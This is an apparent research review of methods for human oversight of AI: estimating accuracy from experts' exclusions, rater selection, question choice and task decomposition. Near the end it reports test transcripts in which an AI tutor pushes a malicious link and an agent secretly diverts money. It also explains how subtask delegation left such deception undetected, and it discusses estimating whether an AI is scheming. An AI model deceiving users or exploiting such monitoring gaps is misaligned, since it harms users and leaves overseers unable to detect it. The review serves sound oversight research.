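The specialist must be chosen at random. If experts were instead asked to rule out the most tempting wrong option, they would catch more than a third of the model's mistakes, and the formula would make the model look worse than it is.

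When every option has a reliable specialist, researchers could also ask the specialists each question in turn until the answer is clear. With four options, this takes an average of 2.25 replies per question. At 80% accuracy, matching 100 full labels would take about 225 replies by asking in turn, compared with about 215 if one random specialist sees each question and the researchers use both the yes and no replies. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, asking in turn would take about 840 replies, compared with 1,320 for asking one specialist at random. So a panel could often supply the full answers itself, and asking one random specialist is most useful when there are few options or there isn't time to send each case to several specialists.

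### What the experiments tested

No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers and generated every yes-or-no label from those answers. The results therefore show how much the estimates vary in practice and confirm that the statistics work when the labels are right, which the derivation already implies.

The estimates for small OpenAI models were compared with accuracy measured on the full set for each of four sets of exam questions. On MedQA, which has four-option medical questions, 300 "no" answers gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the average estimate was also close (77.0% against 78.0%), but the standard deviation across the three runs was 12.5 percentage points.

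Two further tests imitated dividing the work among specialists. In one, a model sorted summaries of medical papers by type of disease, and in the other, it sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. The table gives the model's estimated accuracy, with the estimates' average standard deviation in brackets. The "noes only" estimates used K − 1 "no" answers for every full label.

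| Task | Full labels only | Noes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |
| Financial reports, 496 in the set | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Financial reports, 3,269 in the set | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |

The researchers combined the two kinds of label by weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. This noticeably improved precision in the medical task. The "no" answers added little in the financial tasks, because there were 16 options and the model was usually wrong. Even with 15 "no" answers for every full label, estimates from "no" answers alone varied about twice as much as those from full labels.

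Yin and colleagues also used the noes for training. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for good ways to organise an AI system's work, such as having the model extract the main medical principles before it classifies a summary. The programs normally score each design by its accuracy on questions with known answers. Here they used only the noes, and the resulting designs beat hand-written ones on hard science questions, mathematics and the medical summaries. So noes can guide a search, but comparing the results with hand-written designs doesn't show how much more full labels would have helped.

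One result casts doubt on the size of the improvements. The researchers ran each search with two scores, the raw share q and the accuracy calculated from it, and reported whichever did better. On the science questions, ADAS reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the calculated accuracy. They attribute the gap to the calculated score's greater variance. But the formula stretches real differences and noise equally, so both scores rank any set of designs in the same order. The gap more likely reflects luck in the search, or how the program's language model reacted to different numbers.

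### When specialists are wrong

The formula assumes that a "no" never rules out the true answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, but they did not test the effect. They point to existing methods for handling labels with these problems.

Take the earlier example of 300 noes and a model that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that 15 of the noes (5%) wrongly exclude the true answer. The model avoids the excluded option in about 266 of the 285 sound cases. In the other 15 it does so only when it is wrong, or about three times. The total is 269 out of 300, and the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.69. In general, if a share e of the noes is mistaken and these are no harder for the model than other cases, the estimate falls by

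e(KA − 1)

which here is 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11.

A 5% error rate among the noes is worse than it sounds, though, because most noes come from specialists whose field has nothing to do with the case. With four options, specialists would have to miss about 16% of the cases in their field for 5% of the noes to be false. If they missed 5% of the cases in their field, the estimate would fall only to about 0.76, roughly the same as with a 5% error rate in full labels.

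Specialists' mistakes are more dangerous when the model fails on the same cases. An unusual heart condition, for example, might fool both the cardiologist and the AI. If all 15 false noes fall on questions the model also got wrong, the model never chooses the wrongly excluded option in those cases, and the estimate rises to 0.85. These shared mistakes, which most need to be found, would make the model look better than it is. A designer should therefore test specialists with known cases from their own field, including unusual ones, because easy cases from other fields would reveal almost nothing about shared mistakes.

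The method also needs a closed list of options that don't overlap. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for a software fault could each report whether it comes from their component. That would work if the fault were in one component. But if it arose only when two sound components interact, every engineer could truthfully say no.

### Choosing among overseers of differing skill

Developers who collect comparisons to train a reward model usually treat all their raters as one person. But *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed with one another 23% to 37% of the time.

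In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β, the coefficient for a rater's reliability, depend on the question as well as the person. They simulated four teachers, each less reliable the further a comparison was from their specialism. The teachers compared clips of simulated movement, and a program learned two tasks from their answers. On the first task, making a simulated figure walk, the program averaged 259 out of a possible 1,000 when a random teacher answered each question and 890 when the best-qualified teacher did. On the second, balancing a pole, the averages were 396 and 756. They ran each condition only five times, and the pole scores varied so much that luck might explain that difference, but the walking result is clear.

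The researchers told the program how reliable each teacher was on every question. They say this would not be possible with real people, and suggest estimating expertise from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions. Testing people on questions with known answers in each subject would be safer, because it would also catch those who are consistently wrong.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's specialism. To avoid these, Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried pairing similar clips. This helped slightly with walking but lowered the average score for balancing from 756 to 580, possibly because the program learns little from very similar clips. Choosing pairs that were both similar and hard for the reward model to predict raised the balancing score to 794.

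The most accurate teacher isn't always the most useful. Freedman and colleagues imagine a program that recommends conferences to a student and learns the student's needs by asking professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. Suppose papers on benchmarks have a relevance of 5, and papers on applications have either 6 or 8. A perfectly accurate professor would always prefer applications either way, so the answers can't show which figure is right. A less accurate professor, with a β of 0.5, would prefer them 62% of the time if the figure is 6 and 82% if it is 8. How often the professor makes mistakes therefore shows the size of the difference, which in this example determines which conference to recommend.

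This depends on knowing β accurately and on the mistakes being random. It also takes many answers if the teacher is very unreliable. One of the professors in the example has a β of 0.01, and would choose applications 50.25% of the time in one case and 50.75% in the other. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 answers.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a method in which the program asks the teacher whose next answer should most improve its estimates. Freedman and colleagues added the cost of asking, and let the program plan several steps ahead and decide when to ask. In simulations, their method learned how relevant each kind of paper was more accurately than simpler methods did. But the simpler methods had to learn from the professor with a β of 0.01, so they were bound to do badly. In a fairer comparison, the new method did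 much better when it could choose among the three professors than when it got one at random, although one of the three answered entirely by chance.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a more recent method for choosing the rater and the comparison together, so that a medical question can go to someone who knows medicine.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. This is reasonable for questions about drug doses or broken software. But on questions about offensiveness or political balance, a program that made this assumption would treat people with minority views as unreliable and stop asking them.

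## How can a system choose questions that are both informative and easy to answer?

A program that chooses questions only to reduce its own uncertainty can ask questions that people cannot answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot at first treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, so it asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. A correct answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but the two movements look the same to the owner, who can only guess.

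In active learning, a program chooses its own questions. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the person that traditional methods assume, who knows every answer, never tires and charges the same for easy and hard questions. A question that depends on a small difference, such as "4.9 or 5.1?", would be excellent for such a person.

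### Volume removal

The robot gives each hypothesis about the owner's preference a weight equal to its probability. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that someone with that preference would give that answer. Volume removal, a popular method at the time, picks the question that should remove the most total weight.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the owner likes fast movements or slow ones, each with a weight of ½. If the robot shows one clearly fast movement and one clearly slow one, the owner always picks the kind they like. The answer "fast" leaves the first hypothesis's weight at ½ and reduces the second's to zero, removing ½ in total.

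Now suppose the robot shows the same movement twice. Whichever copy the owner picks, both hypotheses gave that choice a 50% chance, so both weights fall from ½ to ¼. This also removes a total weight of ½, but the hypotheses are still equally likely, so the robot has learned nothing.

In general, an answer with a predicted probability of p leaves a total weight of p. The expected weight removed is therefore

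1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With two options this is largest when the system considers both answers equally likely, which is always true of identical options. No question can score higher than a meaningless one. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a more useful one.

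### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend a different measure, based on entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, in bits. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The information gain of a question is

H(answer) − expected H(answer, given the person's true preference)

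The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew what the person wanted. A good question therefore has an answer that the system can't predict but the person can give easily.

With two equally likely hypotheses, the gain depends on how often the person picks the right option:

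| Person is right | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Suppose the robot owner's score for a speed falls by one point for every metre per second it differs from their ideal, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An owner whose ideal is 3 metres per second would choose correctly 55% of the time between 4.9 and 5.1, and 98% of the time between 2 and 8. Volume removal rates the two questions equally because the robot expects a 50–50 split on both, but averaged over all possible ideals, the first question yields about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.76.

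Information gain also works for questions of fact. The shop owner from the earlier example approves safe and dangerous migration scripts at almost the same rate, so each of his or her answers provides only about 0.0005 bits. The database engineer approves far fewer of the dangerous ones, so each answer provides 0.21 bits, over 400 times as much.

### "About equal" and when to stop

Some pairs will still be close, so Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal". They add a number δ to the choice formula for the smallest difference a person notices:

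P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (r(A) − r(B))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, the formula gives a 46% chance that a person answers "about equal" when the scores are the same. If A leads by 3, the chance is 88% for A and 10% for "about equal". Offering "about equal" reduced wrong answers in the simulations, and knowing that two scores are close helped the system learn in three of the four tasks. However, the formula assumes that people never choose "about equal" because they can't judge, so they still need a separate "can't tell" option.

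Every question also takes someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty in bits, and the system stops when no answer would add more information than the question's penalty. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, and each question has a penalty of 0.1 bits. The first answer adds 0.28 bits and leaves the system 80% confident. A second would add 0.18, so the system asks again. If the two answers agree, it is 94% confident, and a third would add only 0.07 bits, so it stops.

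Bıyık and colleagues' proof that this rule is optimal only compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions. A system that decides after each answer whether to continue can sometimes do slightly better, though the rule is still a good approximation. In the example, there is a 24% chance that a third answer would contradict the first two, which would make further questions worthwhile. When this possibility is included, the third question has a net value of about 0.01 bits.

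### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain in four simulated tasks, which included driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. With 100 simulated users per task, information gain learned preferences faster than volume removal in all four. The users also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on early questions. But simulated users err in the way the choice formula predicts, so real people are a harder test.

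Fifteen people took part in studies of the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve in a study with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced them.

| Result in favour of information gain | Driving | Tossing | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions were easier to answer | Significant | Significant | Significant |
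| Fewer pairs looked the same to people | Significant | Significant | Not significant |
| People preferred the behaviour it learned | Significant | Significant | Not tested |

These are good results for such small studies, but participants first ranked the task's features to make their answers more consistent, which ordinary users wouldn't do. The studies also compared information gain only with volume removal. Random questions might have been a stronger baseline, since in the simulations they led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did.

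### When the system misjudges the person

Choosing questions by information gain favours those that are easy according to the system's model of the person. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of that model limits the method.

Suppose a system is used to find out which of two sources gives more accurate tax advice, and it asks an overseer to compare their replies one pair at a time. The less accurate source writes more fluently, and the overseer picks the more accurate reply only 30% of the time. The system assumes 95%, so it calculates an expected 0.71 bits of information from each answer, and the question looks both easy and informative.

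Each answer multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, in favour of the source the overseer picked. If the penalty per question is 0.1 bits, the system will stop as soon as one source leads by two answers. It will then be 99.7% sure but wrong 84% of the time. More questions would make this worse. Out of ten answers, about seven would favour the wrong source, and the system would put the odds in favour of that source at 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1.

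Suppose a system chooses questions by information gain, but overestimates people's accuracy on some questions and underestimates it on others. The questions where it overestimates their accuracy will look most informative, so it will ask those more often.

One remedy is to learn how noisy each person's answers are. Bıyık and colleagues show how to estimate δ and a general noise level together with the person's preferences. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* instead estimates the reliability coefficient β from questions with known answers. The researchers gave people four goals and asked for each type of feedback five times per goal. In simulations, the estimated β worked about as well as the true β.

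The paper also shows that underestimating β is safer than overestimating it, because a high β makes the system treat every mistake as strong evidence. If the system in the tax example had assumed 60% accuracy, a lead of two answers would have left it only 69% sure. But it would not have asked, because an answer would have given it only 0.03 bits of information.

These remedies have limits. Since β can't fall below zero in this model, the system can at best ignore an overseer who is right 30% of the time, which prevents the confident mistake but doesn't reveal the better source. With a single β per person, an overseer who is right 95% of the time on 90% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest would count as 88.5% accurate, and the system would still trust them on the questions they usually get wrong. Using separate coefficients for different questions helps only if the designer knows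 which questions to separate.

Without questions whose answers are already known, the system can't detect an overseer who consistently mistakes fluency for accuracy. That overseer gives the same answers a reliable overseer would give if the more fluent source really were more accurate.

Theoretical work may exclude such people by assumption. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses when an AI agent should ask its user about a doubtful change in their stored preferences. It assumes that the user is wrong less than half the time, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true. The paper states that its analysis fails without this symmetry. The shop owner's errors clearly lack it, because the owner approves nearly every script whether it is safe or not.

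Active learning may also help less when people have no settled preferences. In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), active learning beat random questions when people had stable preferences but made mistakes in reporting them. When people's preferences varied from one answer to the next, it beat random questions only if the variation was small.

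### Telling people what to look at

A system can also make a question easier by explaining what information it needs. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that first watch a person demonstrate a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may avoid the laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot would then wrongly infer that distance from people doesn't matter and waste its first questions correcting this mistake.

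The method keeps what the robot learned about the features the person demonstrated well and discards what it learned about the features they neglected. Selecting questions by information gain then automatically favours questions about the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it. In simulations without these explanations, the learned behaviour scored 13% higher than with the standard method after five questions, and 11% higher after ten.

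Twelve people then tried the method with a simulated robot arm, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features. Both the corrected starting point and the explanation significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier and reduced people's workload. The corrected starting point led to better-chosen questions but had no effect on workload.

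The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, and told the robot which feature was neglected. A real robot would have to identify the neglected feature itself and might get it wrong. In simulations where one feature was neglected, explanations helped at first but made the results worse if they continued for too long, because people who look at only one feature can't show how to balance it against the others. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

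### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers also want to know which pairs of chatbot replies are worth showing to raters. *CoAct* (2026) describes two common rules. One picks prompts where the language model is least certain what to write, and the other picks pairs where it is least certain which reply people would prefer. The second rule can easily repeat the robot's mistake. The model may be uncertain because it lacks information about what people value, which a rater could provide, or because the replies are almost equally good, in which case the rater may only be guessing.

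*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that avoids close pairs. The rule chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs of replies that the model scored furthest apart. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, it did not consistently beat random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. One small model, Gemma-2B, sometimes lost much of its general ability during training, and the rule did seem to protect against this.

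Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's replies are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. They tested only one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. AI judges supplied all the answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would find the selected pairs easier to compare. A developer who pays experts for each comparison might accept a lot of extra computing to avoid a few comparisons, but this experiment gives little reason to expect such savings.

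### Questions that could change a decision

Information gain treats every bit as equally useful, but an AI agent with a task to finish needs answers that lead to a better result. The value of information, a concept from decision theory, measures this directly:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after hearing the answer − expected result of the best action now

Suppose an agent is booking a flight to London. It is 70% sure that the user wants a morning flight, and the right time of day is worth $100 to the user. It thinks the user is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, but the right seat is worth only $4. The user can answer either question perfectly, but each answer costs them $5 in time and trouble. Asking about the time raises the chance of booking the right one from 70% to 100%, which is worth $30. Asking about the seat is worth only $2, so the agent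 should ask only about the time. If it chose by information gain, it would prefer the seat question, which yields 1 bit, to the time question, which yields 0.88.

An unreliable answer can have no value. If the user is booking for a colleague and is right about the colleague's preferred time only 70% of the time, the answer "evening" leaves the two times equally likely. The agent would do just as well to book the morning flight whatever the user says, so asking doesn't improve its choice, even though the question yields 0.1 bits of information.

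The shop owner's opinion of the migration script is similar. A yes hardly changes the probability that the script is safe, and even a no lowers it only from 90% to 86.5%. If the agent should run the script only when it is at least 95% sure, neither answer should change what it does.

According to *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026), Suri and colleagues (2025) choose questions for tool-using agents by a version of this measure, the expected value of perfect information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate everything the calculation needs: how likely the user is to want each possible thing, how the user would answer each question, and how that answer would change the model's choice. The model asks the best question if its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking it.

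This method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. They also varied the penalty per question in a game where guessing an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10.

| Cost per question | Score with value of information | Best alternative |
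|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

At the highest cost, the method did worse than never asking, which suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, so the calculation can be less dependable where a wrong decision matters more.

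*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared value of information with information gain. In one test, an agent answered ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two approaches gave answers of similar quality, but the information-gain version asked noticeably more questions. In a second test, on preparing meals, the value-of-information agent received examples of users' preferences. It satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new users, in each case about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked.

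The agent also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, because answering straight away would often reveal a misunderstanding as well as asking would. This makes sense for a question about a film, but not for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

Language models simulated the users in these experiments. Nine people read some of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether the agent's final answer was satisfactory. But this doesn't show that real users would answer the agent's questions as well as the simulated ones did.

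Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user, who sometimes replied with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." The agent coped well, even though its model of the user didn't include such replies. But these replies are easy to handle because the agent can tell that it has learned nothing. The test didn't include users who confidently gave a wrong answer.

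## Can a hard question be broken into ones people can answer?

The shop owner can't tell whether a migration script is safe, but could answer smaller questions after the agent tries the script on a copy of the database. Does the copy hold as many orders as the original? Do twenty orders that the owner remembers look right? Does this morning's backup open? Replacing a hard question with smaller ones and combining their answers is called decomposition.

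Breaking a hard question into parts depends on three assumptions. Each part must be easier to judge than the whole, so asking the owner whether the script converts date formats correctly would not help. The parts must also cover what the original question asked. If nobody asks about discount codes, the owner can answer every question correctly and still lose the codes. Finally, someone must be able to combine the answers. That is simple if any failed check means "don't run the script", but harder if the parts are estimates or if one mistake makes others more likely.

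### Training on combined answers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using decomposition to train AI systems on tasks too large for anyone to judge directly. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI could learn to imitate people's opinions of the designs, but those opinions may be poor, and finding out how a design performs takes about ten years.

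In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones and puts them to several copies of an AI assistant. To choose between two transport designs, for example, the person might ask which serves passengers better, what each would cost to build and maintain, and what could go wrong. The person combines the answers into a verdict, and developers train the assistant to give that verdict directly. The improved assistant can then answer bigger subquestions, so the person can take on harder problems in the next round. The person applies their own values when combining the answers, for example in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

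The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the assistant does better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement is enough, because training repeats it. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often far outperform individuals. But organisations also learn from seeing whether their decisions succeed, and this method is meant for cases where such feedback comes too late.

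The researchers' experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program decomposed the problems, and the researchers say the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose real tasks.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition with people on a real task. Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel, which would have made each judgment over 50 times as expensive. The OpenAI researchers avoided this by building the summary in stages:

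1. A program cut the book into short passages, about 200 for an average book.
2. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage.
3. The model summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, then summarised the results, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

At every level, raters wrote example summaries or chose the better of two from the model. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the lowest level was made up of other summaries. This made the work quick, but it also meant that a faithful summary of a mistaken summary counted as good.

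In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level, who sees that summary and not the novel, could easily approve a higher-level summary that repeats the mistake.

To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they scored well below the human ones. Whole-book summaries often read like a list of events, and they scored lower than summaries at any single stage because they contained the errors from every stage.

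Some of what the summaries missed could not be found in any single part of the book. A novelist may show growing resentment through dozens of details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Judging the individual summaries more accurately would not recover that theme, because each judgment could already be correct.

Wu and colleagues thought it might help to let raters consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but the models of the time couldn't handle such long inputs. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the procedure is mainly of historical interest. It is still useful for checking the final summary, because anyone who doubts a statement in it can trace that statement down through the levels to the original passage.

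### Splitting two replies into claims

Decomposition can also help people compare two long chatbot replies. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which GPT-4 splits each reply into claims that each contain one piece of information. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about the acting, the writing and the directing. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler text and draws lines between similar claims in the two replies. Raters can still read the full replies, and they choose between them as a whole, so no one needs a formula for combining the claims.

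In the main study, 160 people each made ten comparisons, five with this interface and five with a plain one. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the preference recorded in an existing dataset of human judgments. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who did not say they were completely certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

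If the mistakes are random, raising accuracy from 62% to 67% roughly doubles the information each answer gives about which reply is better, from about 0.04 bits to about 0.08. One answer from the new interface then gives as much information as two from the plain one, which would justify the extra 18 seconds whenever a plain comparison takes longer than that. The true gain could be much smaller, though, because there were only ten pairs of replies and the overall result was only just statistically significant.

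The study shows little about questions that raters lack the knowledge to answer, because the researchers removed conversations that required specialist knowledge. The interface probably helped people notice and remember what they read. Shi and colleagues say the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might analyse the claims without forming an impression of the whole. A developer who wants to know whether a condolence message is kind should show raters the message in one piece.

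### Sharing the parts with an AI

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested decomposition on much harder questions. They collected 1,886 from nine sources, including expert science questions, facts to look up, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. Over 420 lay raters first answered without help from the study. They could search the web and use AI tools, but were told not to rely on AI alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, responded to each question 20 times, and its most common response counted as its answer. The researchers dropped one source that was too easy for the model. On 952 test questions from the other eight, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

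The researchers then picked 191 questions on which the model was least confident, and gave new raters one of two kinds of help:

- With top-2 assistance, raters saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.
- With subtask delegation, the model split the question into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence. Raters had to answer those where its confidence was below 80%, and could correct the others. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

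The results come from 122 of these questions, because the researchers used the rest to set up their methods. Top-2 assistance raised the accuracy of individual raters from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Most of the improvement came on questions the model answered correctly, where raters went from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, they went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance, and they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Raters were mostly borrowing the model's correct answers, which adds little to using the model alone. Showing people evidence without a suggested answer might avoid this.

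Subtask delegation did worse overall. The table shows how many questions each method got right, going by the majority of raters where several answered.

| Questions | Number | Unaided | Top-2 | Subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
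| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception (three sources) | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report these results as percentages, which makes the differences look more reliable than they are. Compared with unaided raters, delegation scored 25 points higher on QuALITY, a difference of four correct answers, and 10 points higher on FACTS Search, a difference of two. It scored 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a difference of five. Excluding the deception transcripts, delegation produced 36 correct answers, compared with 34 from unaided raters.

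The QuALITY gain is almost no evidence about people, because they were given only 0.5% of the subtasks and the score only equalled the model's own. The FACTS Search result is more encouraging, because raters were given nearly half the subtasks and the combined answers beat both the raters and the model working alone. Many FACTS Search questions can be split into separate look-ups. For example, to find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, a person can look up the year and then the winner.

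The GPQA questions were less suited to this, since many required fitting several pieces of chemical evidence together. For some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked the raters nothing and was still wrong. However, the loss may be overstated, because some of the unaided raters' correct answers may have come from a tendency to pick the first option. The correct option always came first on the screen in this set, and unaided raters chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions.

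### The missing question

Delegation failed worst on the deception transcripts. Unaided raters, asked whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious, got 9 of the 17 right. With delegation, none of the final answers was right. The paper's introduction describes this as no gain, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero on all three sources.

In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so raters could have answered every one correctly without helping to detect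 the deception.

Sending uncertain subtasks to people could not correct this, because the model was rightly confident about gardening. Across the deception transcripts, the model's confidence on the original question was also no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its mistakes. Confidence helped only slightly on the full set of 952 questions. Using it to choose between the model's answer and the raters' raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, while always choosing the better answer would have given 77.8%.

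Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to ask, for each part of a transcript, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. As a quick check, a designer could show someone the list of subtasks without the original question and ask what the list is meant to find out. If the reply doesn't match the original question (for example, "how to look after a garden"), the list needs rewriting. It would also be sensible to keep the original question as the last item, for a person to answer after seeing the rest.

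The model made the same kind of omission in some logic puzzles. It translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the step of finding a solution that fits them all.

### How errors multiply

Even a complete set of easy questions can produce an unreliable answer. The questions in this experiment had nearly nine subtasks each on average. Suppose that a question has nine parts, that the final answer is right only if all nine are, and that people judge each part correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance of a correct final answer is

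0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

Someone who could judge the whole question directly with 70% accuracy would do better. For the final answer to be right 95% of the time, each part would need to be right 99.4% of the time.

Having several people answer each part, or having someone check the answers, can recover most of the loss:

| Method | Each part right | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
| One person per part | 95% | 63% |
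| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 99.3% | 94% |
| Majority of three, mostly shared mistakes | 96.9% | 75% |
| One person, plus a checker who corrects 80% of mistakes | 99% | 91% |

The third row assumes that everyone gets the same 3% of the parts wrong and that their other mistakes are independent. Each person is still right 95% of the time, but a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all three make. Adding more people would hardly help, since even a perfect vote on the other parts would leave the final answer right only 76% of the time. A checker who uses a different method, such as running the script instead of reading it, is more likely to find such mistakes. The fourth row also assumes that the checker never changes a correct answer.

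Some questions can be answered correctly even if people get some of the parts wrong. Suppose nine people each examine one part of a migration script for faults, and the agent runs the script only if nobody reports one. If the script has a single fault, the person examining that part will find it 95% of the time. If the script is sound, there is a 37% chance that at least one person will report a fault that isn't there. This is a good trade for the shop, because after a false alarm an engineer only has to look again, while a missed fault could destroy the database.

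Debate is another way to reduce the number of judgments. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person examines only the part they dispute.

### Parts that experts disagree about

Redundancy and checking help most when a careful person can find the answer to each part of a question. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some parts will remain matters of judgment however finely people divide the question. The paper examines plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. That research would end in an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective.

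One part of that estimate might be how much people can learn about the new system from an experiment on a smaller model deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about this even when they fully understand the experiment. Existing decomposition methods assume that a person can answer each part clearly and correctly, and one wrong judgment about relevance could invalidate every conclusion that depends on it.

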